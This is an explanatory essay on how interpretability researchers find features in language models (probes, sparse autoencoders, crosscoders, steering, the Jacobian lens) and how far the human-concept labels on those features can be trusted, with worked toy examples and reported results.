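# Feature reuse in pretrained language models and whether learned features match human concepts

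## What are features and concepts, and when do they match?

Feature reuse is when a neural network uses an internal pattern it learned from one task in a new task. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on it heavily. Developers train one model on an enormous body of text and then adapt it, at a fraction of the original cost, to tasks such as answering questions or sorting complaints. Researchers who look inside these models find patterns that respond to particular things, and they name the patterns after familiar ideas such as "positive sentiment" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". Each name is a hypothesis, because a pattern can respond to the right texts and be useful in many tasks but still track something slightly different from the idea it is named after.

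### From text to activations

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how this works in the transformer, the design behind GPT, Gemini and Claude. The model splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one. At first, the list holds only information that is true of the token in any context, such as that "pie" often follows "apple". The list then goes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step, the multilayer perceptron, transforms the result. Both steps add to the list instead of overwriting it. Finally, the model uses the last token's list to score every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities.

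An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one piece of text. Nobody decides beforehand what these numbers should mean. Training determines that indirectly by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that control how each layer transforms its input. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. It starts from the pretrained weights, so the patterns those weights produce are available from the first step.

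Beckmann and Queloz explain that a model trained to predict the next token learns only the distinctions that improve its predictions. It will learn to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge, for example, if doing so helps it predict the next token. Prediction error is the only criterion, and a distinction that no person has ever drawn can reduce it just as well as one that everybody draws.

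### Features as directions

Whether features match human concepts depends partly on how "feature" is defined. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions. The first is any function of the input, but this would count a mixture like "cat plus car" as much as "cat". The second is a property of the input that people can understand. Elhage and colleagues resisted this definition because a network could discover something real that nobody yet understands. For example, AlphaFold, the protein-folding model, might discover an unfamiliar chemical structure. The third is a property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron (roughly, one position in the list of numbers). They wrote with this third definition in mind, though they conceded that it is slightly circular.

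Defining features as understandable properties makes them match concepts by definition. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use "feature" for any concept or relation that a researcher sets out to measure, which has much the same effect. A safer definition is that a feature is a pattern in the activations that the model computes and can use, whether or not anyone has a word for it.

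Most research assumes that the pattern is a direction. Think of an activation as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the arrow is a sum of feature directions, each one stretched by how active its feature is:

$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_m w_m$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $x_i$ is the strength of that feature on this text. A sentence about the pyramid-shaped peak of the Matterhorn might have large values for "peak", "pyramid" and "Matterhorn" and values near zero for almost everything else. Early evidence came from lists of numbers for single words: take "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen". (The trick is less dependable than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues report that one well-known set of word lists, GloVe, solved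 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.)

Elhage and colleagues gave a reason to expect this sort of arithmetic. A layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so it can pick out a direction in one step. Working out whether a text is sarcastic may still take many layers of nonlinear computation, even though the model stores the answer linearly.

Beckmann and Queloz point out that $x_i$ can be read as an amount of something for some features but not others. For redness, a larger value can mean a redder thing, but an object can't be more or less the Golden Gate Bridge. For the bridge, the value is closer to how strongly the text evokes it.

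A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, and a model that writes about many subjects presumably needs far more features than that. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions. It works because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. Since the angles are not exact, an active feature slightly changes the values read along other features' directions, which is called interference. Models can tolerate interference if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. For example, a passage about the Eiffel Tower rarely activates features for quantum physics.

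Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Beckmann and Queloz describe superposition in full-size models as a working hypothesis that may turn out to be false.

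The number of features a layer can store depends on how the model reads them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider $m$ features of which at most $k$ are active on any text. About $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough if any method of reading is allowed, but the requirement grows roughly with $k^2$ if each feature must be read through a single weighted sum. In both settings, the number of features can be exponential in the number of dimensions. They also show that the direction that stores a feature can differ from the direction that reads it. For example, if the stored directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, both features can still be recovered perfectly as long as the direction for reading each one is at right angles to the stored direction of the other. So "the direction of the cat feature" is ambiguous, and a good direction for detecting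 cats is not necessarily the one to push in to make the model write about them.

The strong form of the linear hypothesis, that all features are directions, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The weak form, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, since its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of those features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as the same. Lee and colleagues propose that any such claim should name the model, layer, feature and data.

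Whether researchers find a feature can depend heavily on which concept they test for. One example is OthelloGPT, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from activations. Probes trained to tell black stones from white ones were only 62–75% accurate, while probes trained to tell "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99%. The model tracked the board by whose stones they were, and the researchers had first tested for the wrong concept.

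### What a concept is

Philosophers do not agree on what concepts are. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, avoids the dispute by asking what concepts do. A concept applies to some things and not to others, as "metro" applies to both the Munich metro and the London metro. A concept also enables whoever has it to perform certain tasks. For example, a child has learned addition if she can solve moderately difficult sums that she has never seen. She can also learn it partially, and manage positive numbers but fail on negative ones. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. This definition is broad, and it means that the set of human concepts keeps changing.

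Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, makes a related distinction between a concept's extension, the things it covers, and its meaning, which includes what follows from it. The meaning of "cat", for example, includes that a cat is an animal, has four legs and usually has fur. He worries that researchers mostly identify concepts in networks through examples, which don't determine the concept's meaning. A part of a picture that contains a plane also contains a tube with wings. In a similar example from Freiesleben, basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of pictures. A direction that separates them from everything else may then stand for "basketball" or for "orange", and testing on those pictures cannot show which.

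For present purposes, then, a concept is a category people use, with the cases it applies to and a role in their reasoning.

### Two conditions, tried on addition

Freiesleben says that a part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions. The first, coactivation, is that the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept. The second, functional role, is that removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's effect on the model's predictions. In his example, a part of a network represents addition if it is active every time the network adds, and if without it the network fails at sums it used to get right.

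Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) ran a very similar test in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They gave three models all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

Coactivation first. The activations for the numbers did not lie along a single direction. They fitted a generalized helix, which is a straight line for the size of the number together with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In symbols, the activation for a number $a$ is approximately a linear combination of

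$$a, \quad \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \quad \sin\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

nine quantities in all. The circle with period 10 follows the last digit, and the one with period 2 separates odd from even. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, the activations fit a helix for the sum $a+b$.

To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with one number changed. They then replaced the changed number's activation with only the fitted helix of the original number, and measured how far the score of the original answer rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.21. Restoring the complete original activation raised it by 8.34, and using a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. Deleting the helix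 from the activations hurt addition about as much as deleting the activations entirely.

Both conditions hold, at least for small whole numbers, but "number" looks like a more accurate label for the helix than "addition". When GPT-J subtracts 23, the same kind of helix recovers 7.05 out of 7.45. It also has some effect on multiplication and division, although the statistical summary does better there, so the model probably stores something about numbers that the helix misses. A few later layers do the part that is specific to addition, combining the helices of $a$ and $b$ into a new one. Freiesleben's coactivation condition allows the label "addition" because it requires a part to be active when the concept is present but doesn't require it to be inactive otherwise.

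Beckmann and Queloz close this gap by adding a further requirement, specificity. Their example is a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, and on pictures of it. It reached its highest values only when the input contained the bridge, which counts against "bridge" or "famous landmark" as a better name. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model's answer was that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the direction can change the output, but weaker evidence about what it does at ordinary strength, because the intervention went so far outside the normal range.

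Lee and colleagues reach nearly the same two conditions from a technical angle. They distinguish between whether a feature can be read from an activation and whether the model uses it to produce its output. A successful probe supports only the claim that the feature can be read. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that a label can describe a feature accurately even if the feature plays no part in what the network does.

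Freiesleben's example of a failure comes from ResNet, an image classifier in which up to 37 units responded to aeroplanes. The units matched the concept only loosely, and in a follow-up study of such classifiers, removing units reduced performance on the affected class by only about 8% on average. He takes this as evidence that the units do not represent the concept. It is less clear that the network lacks the concept, which may be spread over many units, as we would expect from superposition. The number helix is also spread over many units, and it passes the removal test.

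### What a classifier may rely on

A network that solves a task has learned something useful for it, but many different things can be useful. Freiesleben imagines a network that sorts pictures of sweaters from pictures of shoes, and distinguishes four kinds of feature it might rely on:

- definitional features, such as the overall shape that makes a thing a sweater or a shoe;
- likely cues that people use too, such as the pleats of a sweater or a shoe's laces;
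- likely cues that people do not use, such as a fine texture typical of sweaters;
- spurious features, which happen to go with one class in this particular set of pictures, such as a colour or a background.

Freiesleben concludes that networks may use all of these. One classifier used snow in the background as a sign that an animal was a wolf and not a husky. There is also evidence that networks use cues people ignore. Slight, invisible changes to a picture can turn a classifier's "panda" into "gibbon", and work by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 suggests that some of the patterns behind such errors do predict the class in ordinary pictures. Freiesleben guesses that, for pure prediction, useful concepts that people lack far outnumber the ones they have, though he acknowledges that this is speculation. A classifier that relies on snow will fail on a husky photographed in winter, but the texture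 may keep working for years, even in new tasks, without being what people mean by "sweater".

Combining Freiesleben's two roles with Räz's point about meaning gives three ways a feature can match the concept it is labeled with. First, the feature can be active on exactly the cases the concept applies to. Second, it can relate to other features as the concept relates to other concepts, so that whatever activates "cat" is something the model also classifies as an animal. Third, changing the feature can change the model's output in the way that changing the concept would change a person's conclusion.

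A feature can match a concept in its cases and its use but not in its relations. Suppose a shop's classifier relies on a feature for knitted texture, and a researcher labels it "sweater". In the shop's photographs, the feature is active for every sweater and for no shoe, so the cases match. The use matches too, because deleting the feature stops the classifier from recognising sweaters, and adding it to the activation for a boot makes the classifier output "sweater". The relations don't match, because a sweater is a garment with sleeves and belongs with shirts and coats, while knitted texture belongs with blankets and tea cosies. The label therefore distorts the feature's meaning from the start, but the mismatch isn't visible in the shop's catalogue until the shop starts to sell knitted slippers. The classifier labels these as sweaters, so the cases no longer match either. Knitted texture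 is a proxy, a property that agrees with the intended concept on the data examined and differs from it elsewhere.

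## How do researchers find features in a language model?

Researchers have to find a feature among the thousands of numbers in an activation before they can tell whether it stands for "sweater" or for "knitted texture". Some methods start with a concept, such as truth, and search for a direction that is associated with it. Others break the activations into recurring parts and name the parts afterward. A feature found either way is only a candidate until someone changes it and checks that the model's output changes too.

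### Starting from a named concept

To test whether a model represents statements as true or false, a researcher can collect statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" and label each one true or false. She runs them through the model and records the activation for each at one layer, often at the last token. She then looks for a direction that separates the activations for true statements from those for false ones.

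A common tool is logistic regression. The probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The weights $w$ form a direction in the space of activations, and this direction is the candidate for a "truth" feature. Researchers then need to test the probe on statements that were not in its training data, because a linear probe can almost always separate the two groups perfectly when each activation has more numbers than there are training examples, even if the labels are random. Activations in modern models have thousands of numbers.

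*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses four probes, including logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, and a small neural network. The support vector machine places the boundary as far as possible from both groups. The neural network can also find curved boundaries, but its success is weaker evidence about the language model, because the network may itself compute the answer from information that the language model never combined.

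The remaining probe needs no training at all. It is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones:

$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) introduced "mass-mean probing", which finds a truth direction by subtracting a model's mean activation on false statements from its mean activation on true ones. The paper found that this method identified truth directions better than other linear probes did.

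Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions on the same data. For example, suppose a model's activations have only two numbers. The model stores truth by adding $(1, 0)$ for a true statement and subtracting it for a false one, and it stores formality by adding $c \times (1, 1)$, where $c$ is how formal the text is. If formality is unrelated to truth, it averages out, and the difference of means is $(2, 0)$. The model stores truth in this direction, but reading along it gives $\pm 1 + c$, so a very formal falsehood looks true. Logistic regression would give a direction close to $(1, -1)$, which detects truth better because formality cancels, leaving $(\pm 1 + c) - c = \pm 1$. This example illustrates Garg and colleagues' point that the direction for storing a feature can differ from the direction for reading it.

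The difference of means isolates a concept only if everything else averages out. If the true statements were also more formal, by 1 on average, the result would be $(3, 1)$, a mixture of truth and formality. Logistic regression has a related weakness, since it can use any property that predicts the labels. Researchers try to reduce this problem by varying everything except the concept. For example, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wanted directions for concepts that a prompt implies without naming. For each concept, they averaged the activations over prompts that gave different clues to it and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts.

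None of this tests whether the model uses the direction. Kim and colleagues took a step towards that with image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To find out whether stripes matter to a classifier's "zebra" score, say, a researcher gathers striped pictures and random ones, trains a linear classifier to separate their activations, and takes the unit vector $v$ at right angles to the boundary. This is a concept activation vector. The next step is to compute how the zebra score changes when the activation for a picture $x$ moves slightly along $v$:

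$$S(x) = \nabla g(h(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $g$ is the rest of the network, which turns the activation into a zebra score, and the gradient $\nabla g$ lists how sensitive that score is to each number in the activation. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the final result as the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. If the direction raises the score on 90 pictures out of 100, the result is 0.9. The size of the effect doesn't count, so a concept that raises the score only slightly on every picture gets a 1.

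### Starting from the activations

A researcher who doesn't know what a model has learned can't label examples of it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the dictionary:

$$f_i(h) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot h + c_i), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(h)\, d_i$$

The activity of latent $i$ is $f_i(h)$. It can't be negative. Its dictionary direction is $d_i$, the vector $b$ is a fixed starting point, and $\hat{h}$ is the SAE's approximation of $h$. Training adjusts all of these except $h$ to minimise

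$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(h)\, \|d_i\|$$

averaged over a great many activations. The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second is a charge for activity, which pushes the SAE to use few latents at a time. It includes the length of $d_i$ because otherwise the SAE could avoid the charge by making the activities small and the directions long.

For a toy case, suppose that activations have two numbers and that the model stores three features along three directions, 120 degrees apart:

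$$d_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0), \quad d_{\text{rain}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_{\text{Paris}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

A text about a cat has the activation $(2, 0)$. The right description is 2 of "cat". But the three directions add up to zero, so 3 of "cat" plus 1 of "rain" plus 1 of "Paris" also gives $(2, 0)$, as do infinitely many other mixtures. The squared error is zero for all of them, so only the penalty distinguishes them. It is $2\lambda$ for the right description and $5\lambda$ for the mixture above.

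The encoder has to find that description. Suppose each $e_i$ equals the corresponding $d_i$, with no constants. For the activation $(2, 0)$, the encoder computes 2 for "cat" and −1 for each of the others. The negative values become zero, leaving only "cat". A text with both a cat and rain at strength 2 has the activation $(1, \sqrt{3})$, for which the encoder computes 1, 1 and −2. It picks the right two latents, but at half the correct strength, so the method is exact for one active feature but already fails for two. Real activations have far more dimensions, so the method can handle many more active features, but every SAE assumes that few are active at once.

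The penalty also has two side effects. First, because it grows with activity, the loss for the cat text is lowest when "cat" is at $2 - \lambda/2$, slightly below the true value. Second, if cats and rain often appear together, the SAE may learn "cat in the rain" as a single latent, because a fourth latent pointing halfway between them would describe the combined text with a penalty of $2\lambda$ instead of $4\lambda$. Many recent SAEs drop the penalty, keep only a fixed number of the most active latents, and minimise the squared error alone. This removes the first side effect, but the SAE may still merge concepts that often appear together.

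Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, study when an SAE recovers the model's own features instead of such mixtures. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from one fixed dictionary and that the features occur in enough different combinations. They prove that any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation must sometimes use at least twice as many features. In their example, someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". This describes the usual scene in one word instead of two, but describing a tree on its own then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk".

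Their theory predicts that a larger SAE should keep most of a smaller one's latents and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 latents. This is good evidence that SAEs find something in the model, but it doesn't cover the other 30% or so of latents. SAEs that differ only in their random starting point also still learn partly different dictionaries.

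Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the method could work on a large commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The SAEs did not capture the rest. In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, so only about 12 million were active at least once.

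A crosscoder, as described in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), extends the SAE to two models at once. Both models process the same text, and a separate encoder processes each model's activation. The crosscoder averages the encoders' outputs into a single list of latent activities, which two decoders use to rebuild the two activations. Each latent therefore has one activity but two directions, $d_i^A$ in model A and $d_i^B$ in model B. The ratio $\|d_i^A\| / (\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|)$ is about 0.5 if both models use the latent equally and close to 1 if only model A does. Researchers had previously used crosscoders mostly to see what fine-tuning changed in a model, but Jiralerspong and Bricken compared unrelated models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Training favours shared latents because they reduce the reconstruction error for both models,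 so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model alone.

### Giving a latent its label

A dictionary with millions of latents is too big for people to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) summarises the usual procedure. A program collects texts on which the latent is active. A language model reads them and writes a label, such as "mentions of suspension bridges". The model then uses the label to predict how active the latent will be on each of several new texts. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. If the predictions for four texts are 8, 0, 0 and 6 and the actual values are 9, 0, 1 and 5, the score is about 0.97.

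The score depends on which texts are in the sample. If none of them mention knitted blankets, the labels "sweater" and "knitted texture" lead to the same predictions and get the same score. The label also comes entirely from what activates the latent and, as Ronge and colleagues note, is independent of how the latent affects the model's output.

Templeton and colleagues checked specificity in a slightly different way. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations of each of four latents, from 0 if the label was irrelevant to the text to 3 if it fitted cleanly. Strong activations fitted the labels very well and weak ones less well. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, was weakly active on other bridges and tourist attractions. (They had picked these four for being easy to interpret, so the result is not an estimate for the whole dictionary.)

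The researchers found it harder to measure whether a latent is active on every text its label covers, because that would take an unbiased sample of texts about the concept. They ran only a basic check on one Wikipedia sentence in several languages, which the bridge latent passed.

### Steering and ablation

A label that predicts activity covers only the first of Freiesleben's two conditions. To test the second, researchers change the activation while the model is running and let the remaining layers continue from there. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the two basic operations are

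$$\text{steering: } h \leftarrow h + \alpha v, \qquad \text{ablation: } h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\, v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With an SAE, researchers can also clamp a latent, which means fixing its activity at a chosen value and letting the decoder rebuild the activation.

Ablating one feature's direction can also weaken other features, which violates the assumption that ablation removes only one. In the toy case, a text about rain alone, at strength 2, has the activation $(-1, \sqrt{3})$. Ablating "cat" changes this to $(0, \sqrt{3})$ and lowers the reading for "rain" from 2 to 1.5, even though there was no cat in the text. Some of the damage after an ablation can therefore come from overlap between features, so careful researchers also remove random directions for comparison.

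The best-known demonstrations come from Templeton and colleagues. One latent was active on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in three programming languages. It was also active on other programming mistakes, such as dividing by zero, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence. They labelled it "code error". When they clamped it to three times its maximum on a correct program, the model produced an error message for a mistake that wasn't there. When they clamped it to a large negative value on a faulty program, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the fault. Another latent was active on functions that add, including functions that add only by calling another function. When they clamped this latent while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and said that the function returns a sum.

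These results are strong because the researchers based the labels only on what activated the latents, yet the labels still predicted what clamping would do. On the correct program and the multiplying function, the latent had not been active before clamping. However, the examples are hand-picked, and the clamped values lie far outside the normal range, as they did for the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* was a similar demonstration with the bridge latent, and *The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes an attempt to repeat it with the Eiffel Tower in Llama 3.1 8B. In that attempt, steering worked only in a narrow range of strengths, around half the typical activation size at that layer. AxBench, a 2025 comparison of steering techniques, had found SAEs among the least effective. When steering fails, either the label or the strength may be wrong.

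More recent work routinely uses steering to check automatic labels. Jiralerspong and Bricken labelled their crosscoder's latents automatically, then steered with the ones that looked interesting. Steering with a latent found only in Qwen, labelled "CCP alignment" after the Chinese Communist Party, turned censorship of sensitive Chinese topics on and off. Adding a latent found only in Llama, labelled "American exceptionalism", made the model assert American superiority, but subtracting it produced no behaviour that they could interpret. The evidence for the first label is better because steering in both directions had the effect the label described.

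The researchers also tested the crosscoder on a direction it had not produced, one for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in Llama. They found the shared latents whose Llama directions were closest to it and combined the corresponding directions in Qwen. Steering Qwen with the result made it sycophantic in a very similar way. At least for this behaviour, the crosscoder's dictionary seems to translate between Llama's directions and Qwen's.

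### Concepts a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues start from the model's vocabulary. For each token, their method finds the direction that makes the model more likely to output that token, either immediately or later in the text. They call it the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. In this case the inputs are the numbers in the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and the outputs are the numbers in the final layer at the same token or a later one, $t'$. The researchers average this table over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

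$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

The model's matrix $W$ turns the final layer into a score for every token, so each row of $W J_\ell$ is a direction at layer $\ell$ that corresponds to one token. On a single prompt, a direction may lead to a word only because of that prompt's particular question. Averaging over prompts leaves the direction's general tendency to produce the word. Applied to an activation, the lens gives a ranked list of words.

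Neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor its correct answer mentions spiders, yet "spider" ranks high on the list in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. To test whether the model uses this concept, the researchers measured how far the activation extends along the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two values. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

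Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the "spider" direction doesn't just contain some "8", since both swaps should then take effect in the same layers.

A model can also use the same direction to answer several questions. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of this research, replacing "France" with "China" changes the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. The full results are more mixed. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps made the correct new answer the model's top answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

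One experiment shows most clearly what the Jacobian lens adds to the other methods. The researchers computed concept directions as differences of means and split each one into a combination of up to 16 Jacobian lens directions and a remainder. The combination accounted for only 6–7% of the concept direction's variance. But when the model had to name an item it had been asked to think of, swapping the combination for another item's brought the new item into the top five answers 59% of the time, while swapping the remainder did so 5% of the time. Most of what a difference of means picks up therefore has little effect on what the model can report.

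A model may use a feature for one task and not for another, so a claim that it uses a feature has to specify the task. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" along the lens directions. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An ablation study that tested only the continuation would have wrongly suggested that the model doesn't use the "Spanish" direction at all.

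The Jacobian lens conveniently labels each direction, but only with a single token. "Prompt injection", a kind of attack hidden in the text a model reads, can appear only as "prompt" and "injection", and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens produces lists of tokens that are mostly noise. The researchers could not make sense of some lists even in later layers.

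### What each method can establish

A probe can detect only the properties its labels define. The first probes in the Othello research used labels for black and white stones, so no amount of training would have led them to "mine" and "yours". But probes take little compute to train, and they directly test whether a particular property is readable at a particular layer.

An SAE can find patterns that researchers weren't looking for, as it did with the "code error" latent. But training one takes a lot of compute, and researchers then have to guess what each latent means. Some newer methods describe an activation in free text instead of using a dictionary of latents. One trains a network to write a description from which the original activation can be reconstructed. These descriptions can express whole phrases and relations, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that they can also include things that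 are not in the activation.

None of these methods would automatically catch the mistake in the shop's classifier. A probe trained on the shop's sweaters and shoes would find a direction that separates them, and that direction would already be labelled "sweater". An SAE might well learn a separate latent for knitted texture, but a language model that labelled the latent using the shop's catalogue would probably call it "sweater" too.

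## How far can the label on a feature be trusted?

Automatic labels are right often enough to be useful, but a wrong label looks the same as a right one. Ronge and colleagues found many right and many wrong labels when they tried to repeat Templeton and colleagues' results on Llama 3.1 8B, a model that anyone can inspect. They used a public set of SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers, each with 32,768 latents. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the labels.

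### Coffee and coffins

A latent in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", behaved much as the Golden Gate Bridge latent had in Claude. It was active on words about coffee in English, German and Japanese. The researchers wrote sentences at four levels of relevance to coffee, from quantum physics to cappuccino, and the latent's activity rose at each level. Adding the latent made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita, and subtracting it removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. Some abstract labels also matched what their latents did. Steering with a latent for phrases such as "would have" filled even an explanation of photosynthesis with conditionals.

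Other labels named a concept when the latent was responding to a word or part of a word. A latent in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", was active on the token "coff", and therefore also on "coffin". When the researchers subtracted it from a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A "Morocco" latent responded to "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals". A latent labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was just as active on a photographer's exposure settings, and subtracting it removed the word "exposure" from a text about cameras.

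In these three cases, the latent's effect on the output matched what activated it, and only the label was wrong. A steering test that used only prompts about drinks could easily have confirmed "coffee" as the label for the "coff" latent, because both labels lead to the same prediction for those prompts.

Some latents were harder to describe at all. One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison". Another, labelled as being about climate change, was active on 96.67% of all tokens. A further group reached by far their highest values on the marker that opens every text, which has nothing to do with labels such as "monetary values and financial information". (Steering with that latent still mostly produced text about money.)

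Labels also failed to distinguish similar latents. More than 150 latents across the 32 layers had labels that mentioned coffee, including five in layer 18. For each of these five, the researchers chose ten terms that fitted its label better than the others, such as "WiFi" for "references to cafés and coffee culture". They then measured the rescaled activations of all five latents on each set of terms. The latent whose label fitted best was the most active on only two of the five sets.

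The effect of steering depended on its strength. Steering with a tennis latent changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis at strength 2. A latent for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at strength 5 and hot tea at 6, and the grammar had started to break down by 8. A latent labelled "pigeons and airborne topics", however, turned a hummingbird into an American robin at every strength tested. The strength needed also varied between latents, since 2 was enough for the coffee latent in layer 18 while others needed 10 or more.

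It's hard to say how common such failures are. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They also generated the continuations with one random seed, so a switch from baseball to soccer may be partly chance. Their dictionaries were about a thousandth the size of Anthropic's largest. They make the narrower argument that if a few hours of looking can turn up labels like these, nobody should rely on an unchecked label where safety depends on it. That seems right to me only in the weak sense that every label needs its own test.

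### What a random model scores

A high label score means little without a baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) provided one by training SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which have learned nothing.

For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 latents and had Llama 3.1 70B write the labels. They then gave the same model texts with some tokens marked, and had it predict from the label whether the marked tokens activated the latent. They scored these predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct marking ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

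The trained version scored higher than the random version in the smallest models, but their scores overlapped in the largest. The researchers also ran a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new list of random numbers every time it occurred, so two occurrences of "coffee" started with different numbers. The control scored near 0.5 in every case.

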